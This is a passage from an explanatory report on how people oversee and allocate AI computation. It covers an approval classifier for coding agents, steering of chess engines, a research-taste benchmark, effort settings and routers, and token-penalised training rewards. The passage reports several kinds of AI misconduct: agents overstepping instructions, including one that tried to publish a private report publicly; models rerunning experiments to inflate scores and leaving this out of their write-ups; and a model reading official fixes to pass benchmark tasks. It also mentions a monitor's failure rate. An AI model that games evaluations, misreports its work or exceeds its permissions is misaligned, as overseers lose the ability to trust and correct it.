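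Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a classifier, a language model that reviews riskier calls before they run. The company made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the study. It sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad call. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

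The classifier isn't reliable enough to replace careful reviewers. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had permitted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Both the users and the classifier were deciding whether a call was safe, not whether it was useful. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which would have delivered the report but also leaked it. Harmless calls that achieve nothing don't reach the user, because Claude Code reads files and searches text without asking. An agent could therefore search the same folder 50 times, and the approval records would show no objection.

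People also seem to agree more about safety than about usefulness. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators who rated the same agent runs gave identical scores 91.5 per cent of the time for the risk of the tool calls and 49.6 per cent of the time for helpfulness. Some of this gap may arise because most calls are harmless, which makes it easy to agree on risk. The helpfulness scores also covered the agent's work as a whole, so agreement on whether a single call was worth making could be higher or lower.

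When Claude Code shows users a plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. A plan lets users see what the agent intends to do and why, so they can object that the approach is wrong or that half the steps are unnecessary. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' advice to have overseers judge the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the rejected plans would have worked.

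## People directing a machine's search: chess engines and research experiments

A user who rejects an agent's plan is responding to a choice the agent has already made. In computer-assisted chess and AI research, people can instead decide for themselves which line of play or experiment gets the machine's time. Both activities can also end in a score, which gives some indication of whether the person chose well.

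### Steering a chess engine

A chess engine searches the possible moves and replies from the position on the screen and lists the moves it rates highest. Because it spreads its effort over many branches, it searches each only to a limited depth. A player who wants to know more about one branch can enter its moves by hand and restart the search from there. If the engine searches 20 moves deep, entering the first ten moves of a line extends the search to 30 moves along that line, but the engine doesn't search the other lines in the meantime. The player decides which lines to explore this way, how long to run the engine on each, and when to stop and move. Players have days to do this in correspondence chess, but they play on an ordinary chess clock in freestyle chess, which allows any mix of people and machines.

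In June 2005, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament against teams of strong grandmasters. They used three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Cramton's US rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400, while grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, chosen from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then investigated different lines. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared two engines' evaluations. They credited their success partly to knowing how each engine evaluates certain kinds of position, and partly to seeing past the depth at which the engines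 stopped searching.

Some of the useful computing happened before the games began. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of engine games, and an important early move came from a correspondence game he had found. Later in that game, nearly every engine ranked the same quiet pawn move first. The pair played a queen move instead, because they thought it would force their opponent to misplace a piece, and they went on to win. They used their time less well in an earlier match, when they studied a possible knight sacrifice for a long time without reaching a clear conclusion, then made a bishop move that brought them close to defeat.

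The other three games of the final were draws, so the title depended on a single win from a prepared opening. Results from the rest of the field are better evidence that human help was useful. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, entered in versions with 16 and 32 processors, but neither reached the quarter-finals. One program running without human help did reach them, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine then outclassed it.

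More steering isn't always better. A player quoted in ChessBase's *Eleven qualify for main freestyle tournament* described a teammate running between eight computers to enter moves. The player thought two or three computers would have been enough, and that one engine left running in the background would probably have worked better.

### As the engines improved

Machines playing alone soon caught up. In the third event, in 2006, three copies of the engine Rybka reached the tie-breaks on their own. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won that event and the sixth, in 2007, as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel recounts in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Nickel also observed that few of the highest-rated players beat the specialists in computer-assisted chess, which suggests that directing an engine is a separate skill from playing well.

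In the sixth event, a copy of Rybka running alone on 32 processors came first in the main tournament. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that only a few experienced human freestylers qualified for the final alongside it. But the machine came sixth of ten in the final, which was won by the team of Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an International Master. People could still add something to the best engines in 2007, but much less than the 2005 results had suggested.

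None of these tournaments was a controlled comparison, in which both sides would have the same engine, hardware, opening preparation and clock, and a person would steer only one of them. Freestyle teams differed in all four. A grandmaster who beats a lone program may have chosen better lines to search, or may just have known the opening better.

Correspondence chess gives players time to steer their engines thoroughly, but draws became more common as engines improved, and nearly all top-level games now end in one. Steering may still help, since both players do it, but with so few decisive games, any advantage is hard to measure. If 97 games in 100 were drawn and the better steerer won two of the other three, it would take roughly 2,300 games to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that advantage from luck. A tournament in which 17 players all meet once has 136.

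### TasteVal: choosing experiments on a fixed budget

Research on AI offers a less saturated test, because experiments take hours on specialised chips and researchers always have more ideas than chip time to test them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared people and language models at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, with many of the controls that freestyle chess lacked. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test sets the problem and measures the other two abilities.

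The test consists of eight open-ended tasks in AI development, which the researchers keep secret so that models can't learn the solutions. They published one other task, which is not part of the test. Its aim is to choose 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is how well the trained model predicts good text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu pages more than four times. It is hard to know without an experiment whether repeating them is better than using the space for carefully filtered German, and each experiment uses up part of the budget.

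The person or model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The coding agent isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. The limit is 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so the test measures how well someone uses experiments, not how efficiently they think.

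Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading about the relevant field first, but didn't allow them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Each model made six attempts per task. The main measure is:

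compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip-hours the model needed to reach it

The score used is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert finishes with some score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. The worse run always counts as having used the full 40 hours, even if it reached its final score at hour 30 and did not improve afterwards, so the measure also penalises running out of good ideas.

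Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3. The table includes some of the other results, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert's solution gets 1.

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
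| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 27.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.3 |

The intervals are wide because results on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 therefore did better than the experts on average, but not necessarily on every task. It also refused one of the eight tasks, though its average is almost the same (2.25) when that task is excluded for everyone. The newest models' multipliers are indirect, because the researchers compared those models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result into expert units. But the comparison favours the people in one respect, because it sets a model's average over six attempts against the best of several experts. A model run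 cost 282 dollars including chip time, while an expert cost 9,123 dollars.

Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), while final scores still double about every 14.6 months. The two trends are compatible because late improvements are hard to find. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

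### Where the experts were still better

The experts proposed about twice as many experiments as the leading models, usually changed one thing at a time, and were quicker to cancel an experiment that was going badly. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

The experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation, which gives slightly different scores when the same model is trained twice. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was real. Measuring the variation gains nothing by itself but leads to better decisions later, as the first reveal does in the example with two hidden parts.

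Models have also failed on a task that required a new idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. It compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15 per cent after they adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help.

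Both models then used part of their budget to rerun nearly identical training so that chance would eventually produce a good score. The transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

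Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, tried to build the published method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. In this case we know the abandoned approach was good, but a person who saw only the failed experiments might well have approved of stopping.

Owen and Bye's results are consistent with TasteVal's. Sol was less efficient than the experts on TasteVal too, and TasteVal tasks can be solved without a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either. Epoch's standard was also demanding, because the human method had worked well enough to publish. Many human teams with 3,000 chip-hours would presumably have failed to match it.

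In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt means stopping too early, which results from TasteVal suggest is becoming less common. In that benchmark, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs were still improving after 30 hours, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's. But models in TasteVal are given their score after every attempt, whereas a research report has no score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with could still see their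 scores.

### Overseeing a better experimenter

If an overseer chooses experiments less efficiently than the system does, training the system to follow the overseer's choices would make the system worse. Averaged across TasteVal, an agent that chose experiments only as well as the best expert would need 40 hours to do what Opus 5.5 does in about 17. But an overseer doesn't have to make every choice. Cramton and Stephen often started from moves that their chess engines agreed on, and overruled the engines where they thought they knew better.

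Suppose a model picks the better of two experiments 70 per cent of the time. An overseer who is right 60 per cent of the time and always decides will reduce that to 60. If the overseer instead overrules the model only when confident that it chose wrongly, and does so in 10 cases out of 100, correcting eight bad choices and spoiling two good ones, the proportion of good choices rises to 76 per cent, even though the overseer may be the worse judge overall. This gain depends on people knowing when they are right. Checking for random variation is a promising place to start, because the models were weak at handling it and the best experts were strong. An overseer can insist on repeated runs without knowing which experiment should come next.

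Asking the model to state its predictions and stopping conditions before it sees an experiment's results would also help. Opus 5.0 often did this, with numerical predictions, when Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments. An overseer could compare these statements with what happened, which is easier than judging whether the experiment was the best one available.

It is less clear that people can recognise a good experiment when someone explains it to them. In TASTE, a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals. Their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The figure rose to 68 per cent when they revised their scores after discussion and the benchmark kept only the scores they felt confident about. Discussing a proposal may help, although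 keeping only confident scores could explain some of the increase. Nobody ran the experiments to find out which were better. In the exam study described earlier, an argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so a persuasive case for an experiment could mislead an overseer too.

TasteVal's records would allow a more direct test. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between predicting no change in score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. Experts could make the same predictions, some with the model's explanation for choosing the experiment and some without.

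METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) studied something closer to a freestyle team, since people worked with a model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment measures how much a better model helps people, but measuring their own contribution would require comparing these teams with the same models working alone.

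An overseer may also be bad at judging experiments but good at judging what is worth finding out. *TastyBench* (2025) calls these abilities tactical taste and strategic taste, and compares them to choosing how to climb a mountain and choosing which mountain to climb. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading researcher, but mostly failed to choose better questions. That supports leaving the choice of questions to people, though the study compared the models with only one, unusually successful researcher.

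Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found nearly the opposite. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, the score depends on how closely a proposal resembles work people chose to do, so a better idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

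## Effort settings and automatic routing in deployed products

Chatbot users can now influence how much a model computes. Many products have an effort setting that lets a user or developer choose how much the model reasons, usually from levels such as low, medium and high. Some have had an automatic router, a program that reads each message and sends it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before answering. In both cases, before the model starts on a question, a person or a program estimates how much reasoning the question needs.

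*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers build effort settings. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Software interrupts Qwen3's reasoning when it reaches a budget. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token, so the setting roughly represents how much weight to give to saving computation.

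If an effort setting only changed the penalty on each token, a higher setting would add reasoning only where it helps. In the earlier example, where each 100 tokens helped half as much as the 100 before, cutting the penalty from 0.08 to 0.02 per 100 tokens would move the best stopping point from 300 tokens to 500. But if the first 100 tokens settle an easy question for certain, the model should stop there under either penalty.

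### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chooses based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed and the user's explicit intent, such as a request to "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included "when users switch models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness". The *GPT-5 system card* gives the same list.

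After the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance and that many people blamed the router. The Decoder reported complaints that the routing was opaque, that it didn't always pick the most capable version, and that older models such as GPT-4o had disappeared without warning. Some users suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. Paying customers had also lost much of their allowance of reasoning requests. OpenAI raised that allowance to 3,000 messages a week, at least temporarily, and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking.

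The complaints don't show how often the router chose wrongly, because a user sees one answer and doesn't know what the other model would have written.

### What the router's training signals measure

None of OpenAI's signals measures exactly the value of computation, which for a router is the expected improvement from sending a message to the reasoning model, minus an allowance for the longer wait and extra processing.

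A user who switches to the slower reasoning model is probably dissatisfied with an answer, but that doesn't show that more thinking would have improved it. Suppose the fast model gets 160 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the reasoning model would have got 100 of those right. Users notice half of the errors it would have corrected (50) and half of the others (30), and switch each time. They also switch after 20 right answers because they dislike the style. More thinking would have corrected an error in only 50 of these 100 cases. It would also have corrected 50 wrong answers that users believed and so didn't switch after.

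A user who switches from the reasoning model to the fast one probably found the wait too long. The switch is useful evidence of how much the user values time, but not of what the computation costs OpenAI. A lot of waste also goes undetected, because a user who waits 30 seconds for an answer has no way of knowing whether the fast model would also have got it right.

Preference rates are more informative if people compare both models' answers to the same question. Otherwise, the router's choices distort them. If the router sends easy questions to the fast model, users will tend to like that model's answers, which reveals little about how it would handle harder ones. Sending a small share of messages to a randomly chosen model would correct for this. The ratings would still partly reflect raters' tastes, such as a preference for answers that took longer.

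Measured correctness is the training signal that comes closest to the value of extra computation. A developer can run both models repeatedly on questions with known answers and compare their success rates, and then only has to decide how much extra computation a given improvement justifies. But requests for advice or a better paragraph have no known answers to check against, so a router trained this way has to extrapolate to them from maths and code, which may not be reliable.

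In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs these signals or how much weight it gives to the cost of computation. OpenAI pays that cost, so it has a reason to weigh it heavily, and users can't check whether it did.

### Returning the choice to users

Over the next year, OpenAI gradually gave the decision back to users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list these changes for its free plan and its paid plans, of which Go is the cheapest:

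| Date | Plans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Plus, Business, Pro | Users can choose how long the reasoning model thinks |
| December 2025 | Free, Go | Automatic switching to reasoning ends, but users can still select it |
| August 2026 | Plus, Pro | A slider sets how much thought goes into a response |
| August 2026 | Free, Go | A Think button for harder questions |
| September 2026 | Plus, Pro | Automatic switching to reasoning ends, except for safety |

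OpenAI said it made the December change to maximise choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a second-hand account, gives a commercial reason. It reports that the use of reasoning models among free users had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent in four months, but that the router had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred speed to better answers.

Those figures don't show whether the users or the router chose better. If reasoning was worth the wait for 7 per cent of uses, people choosing by hand had missed most of those cases, but if it was worth the wait for only 1 per cent, the router had mostly made people wait for too little benefit. The number of daily users doesn't show which is true either, because someone who leaves during a long wait never sees whether the answer was better.

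In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time at its Standard and Light levels because it had observed that users prefer faster responses, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Tan and colleagues' participants had rated slower answers as more thoughtful, but people can find an answer thoughtful without being willing to wait for it every time. The same update unintentionally shortened the thinking time at the Extended level too, and OpenAI didn't restore it until 4 February. People who had asked for extra thinking therefore got less than before for more than three weeks.

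By late October 2026, ChatGPT users on the main paid plans could choose among levels called Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, though the top levels were limited to certain plans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business customers still had a setting that automatically added thinking when Instant was selected. Free users had a Think button that made a smaller model reason. The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users had lost access to frontier reasoning models, and OpenAI replied that free users' new default model was better than the old one.

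The effort level a user selects influences how much a model thinks but doesn't fix it, because the model also adjusts its own reasoning. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said the fast version would reason a little on harder questions and the reasoning version would adapt its thinking time to the task.

The levels users pick would make poor training labels. When OpenAI introduced the thinking-time control, it saved each user's choice for all later questions until the user changed it. If someone chose Extended for a tax problem and then asked for a pancake recipe, the recipe request would also be labeled Extended, even though the user may not have considered how much thought it needed.

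### What more effort buys

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't easily tell, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. Car repairs are one example, and Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is another. A right answer at high effort doesn't show whether low effort would have been enough, so they ran the same tasks at each effort level and compared the results.

They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The four benchmarks were AIME 2026 (30 maths problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks for agents) and 44 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers didn't run the proprietary models at their maximum level because of the expense, so "very high" below means the level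 beneath the maximum.

More effort usually helped, but by very different amounts. Going from low to very high effort raised Luna's accuracy on AIME from 75.7 to 96.7 per cent, but Sol's only from 96.7 to 99.7. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at very high, where it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before. This isn't good evidence that the extra thinking did harm, because each agent task ran only once per level, and two runs at the same level would also differ. In a separate set of coding tasks with four runs per level, such reversals were about as common as would be expected by chance.

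The costs were more consistent. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. That is an extreme case. On Terminal-Bench, very high effort cost about 2.5 times as much as low effort for Sol and 3 times as much for Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task, partly because the agent called the model about twice as often and the model had to reread a growing record of the work each time. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. In one agent test, Luna needed 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

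These comparisons overstate the waste because they use hindsight, counting every check that found nothing wrong as wasted. But Sonnet 5's extra checking on Terminal-Bench went mostly to work that was already right. Between low and very high effort, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model adapts to the task.

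Sol spent some of the extra effort finding the official solutions. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks come from real software projects, whose stored history can contain the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at very high effort. With the history available, it solved 61.4 per cent of tasks at low effort and 77.3 per cent at very high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1 per cent at both levels. In this small sample, the apparent benefit of extra thinking disappeared once Sol could no longer look up the solution. A user who saw only the effort level and the passed tests would have concluded that the extra thinking had helped.

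### Trying again after a failed check

Sun and colleagues also asked each model to read the task description and choose the lowest effort level at which it could solve the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. The models usually chose at low effort, and more thought might have improved their choices but would also have used more computation. Lin described this regress, in which deciding how much to think itself takes thinking.

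A simple rule that the researchers call naïve laddering worked better. The model starts at its lowest reasoning level and makes a fresh attempt at the highest level only if an external check finds that the first attempt failed. Suppose a low attempt costs c, a high attempt costs h, and low effort succeeds with probability p. The average cost is then:

cost of laddering = c + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h whenever p is greater than c/h. If low effort costs a fifth as much as high effort, laddering saves money as long as low effort solves more than a fifth of the tasks. The threshold is somewhat higher if the tasks that low effort fails also cost the most at high effort.

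Laddering matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest level for every model on every benchmark. The median saving was 25.3 per cent on AIME, 41.5 per cent on GPQA and 15.5 per cent on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks with laddering, but it was cheaper for only four and cost 88.3 per cent more for DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

Part of the gain in success comes from the scoring method. The researchers calculated the gain from the recorded runs and counted a task as solved if either the low or the high attempt passed, so laddering could never solve fewer tasks than high effort alone. Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the separate set of coding tasks by giving every strategy a second attempt after a failure. The table shows the success rate and the average cost per task. GLM-5.2 has no low setting, so its two levels are high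 and maximum.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then very high | Very high, then very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

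Using very high effort on both attempts solved the most tasks, so whether laddering is better depends on the price of computation. With Luna, very high effort both times solved 13.5 more tasks per 100 than laddering, at about 87 cents per additional success. With Sol, it solved only 3.1 more, at about $73 each. The same user could sensibly start at high effort with Luna and low effort with Sol.

The user's waiting time also adds to the cost of a task. Sun and colleagues valued it at the average US wage of 33.54 dollars an hour, which raised Sol's cost per SWE-Bench Pro task from 1.24 dollars to 4.62 dollars. This assumes that the user sits idle while the agent works, so 4.62 dollars is far too high for someone who does something else in the meantime.

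Laddering also needs a reliable check, such as a set of software tests, and many real tasks lack one. A chatbot user who decides a fast answer is wrong and switches to a slower model follows the same rule, with their own judgement as the check. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam answers, people who saw no explanation rejected 46 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of right ones. If a fast model got 76 of 100 answers right, as Sol did at low effort on Terminal-Bench, users who judged like that would ask for 41 retries, 30 of them for answers that were already right, and would accept 13 wrong answers. Most of the study's participants couldn't solve the exam problems themselves, so people should do better on questions they understand.

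### One budget for a whole exam

A user who chooses an effort level for each question never has to decide which questions deserve the most computation. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make that decision. Each model took an exam of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, each with a stated point value, with one token budget for the whole exam. The model could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them later. The best strategy is to favour questions that offer many points for few tokens and to give up on those the model can't solve.

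The seven models were two small DeepSeek-R1 models, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

The models mostly worked from top to bottom. The table gives average rank correlations between the number of tokens used on a question and three features of that question. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

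| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Higher point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

A weak correlation with point value can be reasonable, because a valuable question may be too hard to be worth attempting. Fan and colleagues therefore had each model solve every question separately with a generous budget, to estimate how many tokens it needed and whether it could succeed at all. In ten-question exams with random point values, ordered from easy to hard, models worked on the questions offering the most points per token no more often than chance would predict. Almost a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed even with the generous budget.

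When easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard ones first reduced the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. The models still worked mostly from the top, so they used up tokens on hard questions worth few points. Telling models to plan their token use led the open models to attempt more questions, but not to favour those worth more points.

An equal split is a useful comparison because it takes no judgment. Fan and colleagues gave each question the same share of the budget and had the model solve it separately. With five questions, the models' own allocation scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the equal split on average. With 20 questions, it scored 5.0 points lower, and all seven models did worse. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of handling 20 questions in one text, which the separate prompts avoided.

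### How well do users choose?

In both studies, models were poor at predicting which tasks needed more computation. An equal split did better on long exams, and a rule that added computation only after evidence of failure did better on single tasks. This suggests that developers should give a model feedback during the work instead of asking it to predict how much computation it will need, at least until models learn through training to ration computation.

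Neither study tested human users, and OpenAI's usage figures don't show which settings people should have chosen. Researchers could test human choices directly and fairly easily with Sun and colleagues' records. They could show programmers the same task descriptions, ask them to choose an effort level for each, and look up whether the model succeeded at that level and at what cost. They could then compare the programmers' choices with the models' own choices, random selection and laddering.

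Users know things that the task description may leave out, such as how serious a wrong answer would be and whether they are waiting for the result. This helps them decide how much a better answer is worth to them, even though they may be no better than models at predicting how much computation the task needs.

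## Replacing human judgment with a reward that charges for thinking

A developer can ask people only how much a correct answer is worth relative to computation, rather than have them rate individual computations. A program then scores each result and subtracts a penalty based on how many tokens the model used.

Suppose a model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, and 2,000 more tokens of reasoning would raise that to 85 per cent. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the extra tokens add 0.05 to the expected reward, or 0.025 per 1,000 tokens, so they are worth using only if the penalty per 1,000 tokens is less than 0.025. With a penalty of 0.01, the extra reasoning raises the expected reward by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, while a penalty of 0.04 changes it by 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03.

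The extra reasoning adds only about five right answers per 100 questions, so a person reading the traces one by one might score it lower nearly every time. A program that averages the reward over thousands of attempts avoids this mistake.

### Rational metareasoning, step by step

De Sabbata and colleagues built such a reward from the value of computation. For a question x with the right answer y, a trace z of l(z) tokens earns:

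reward = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × l(z)

P(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing the trace, and P(y | x) is the probability that it gives it without one. The difference between their logarithms measures how much the trace helped. The charge per token is γ, which the researchers set at 0.1. Both probabilities come from the model in training, so the method needs no separate reward model. Training repeats four steps:

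1. The model writes four traces for each question.
2. A program computes each trace's reward and subtracts the average for that question.
3. The program discards traces with below-average rewards. It can also discard any that lead to a wrong answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model to imitate the remaining traces, and use the result to write the next round's traces.

With invented numbers, one question might go like this:

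| Trace | Tokens | Probability of the right answer | Its logarithm | Charge | Reward relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 6.0 | +3.19 |
| B | 90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 9.0 | +0.19 |
| C | 100 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 10.0 | −0.76 |
| D | 50 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 5.0 | −2.62 |

The model learns from traces A and B. Trace C is the most likely to lead to the right answer, but raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.05 to its logarithm, which offsets the penalty for half a token. Trace D is the shortest but leads to a wrong answer, which lowers its reward as much as 68 extra tokens would.

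The table leaves out P(y | x) because it is the same for all four traces and cancels out when the program subtracts the average. This term compares each trace with answering immediately, which makes the reward resemble the value of computation, but it has no effect on which traces the model imitates. The model therefore learns which of its traces help most for their length, but not whether it should have reasoned at all.

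De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models from 2024 for five rounds, using questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. For comparison, they also trained the same models with STaR, an earlier method that selects traces only by whether the answer is right. The 3-billion-parameter model used 171 tokens per question, compared with 223 under STaR, and its accuracy was 50.1 per cent, compared with 47.4. The 8-billion-parameter model used 146 tokens, compared with 215, and its accuracy was 63.5 per cent, compared with 61.9. The reductions in tokens, 23 and 32 per cent, are larger than the margin of error, while the differences in accuracy are within it.

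It is less clear that the models learned when to think. The researchers called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model's traces were 50 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 per cent under STaR. The larger model's traces were 36 per cent shorter on easy questions under both methods, so it had learned to write less on easy and hard questions alike.

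The larger model also did worse than STaR on a broad exam outside its training data, scoring 36.4 per cent against 40.2 while using 43 fewer tokens per question. De Sabbata and colleagues call the performance similar because the margins of error overlap, but the gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the two results are independent. If the gap is real, the model lost nearly 0.9 of a correct answer on the paper's accuracy scale for every 1,000 tokens it saved, a trade-off few users would accept.

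### A charge that is too high

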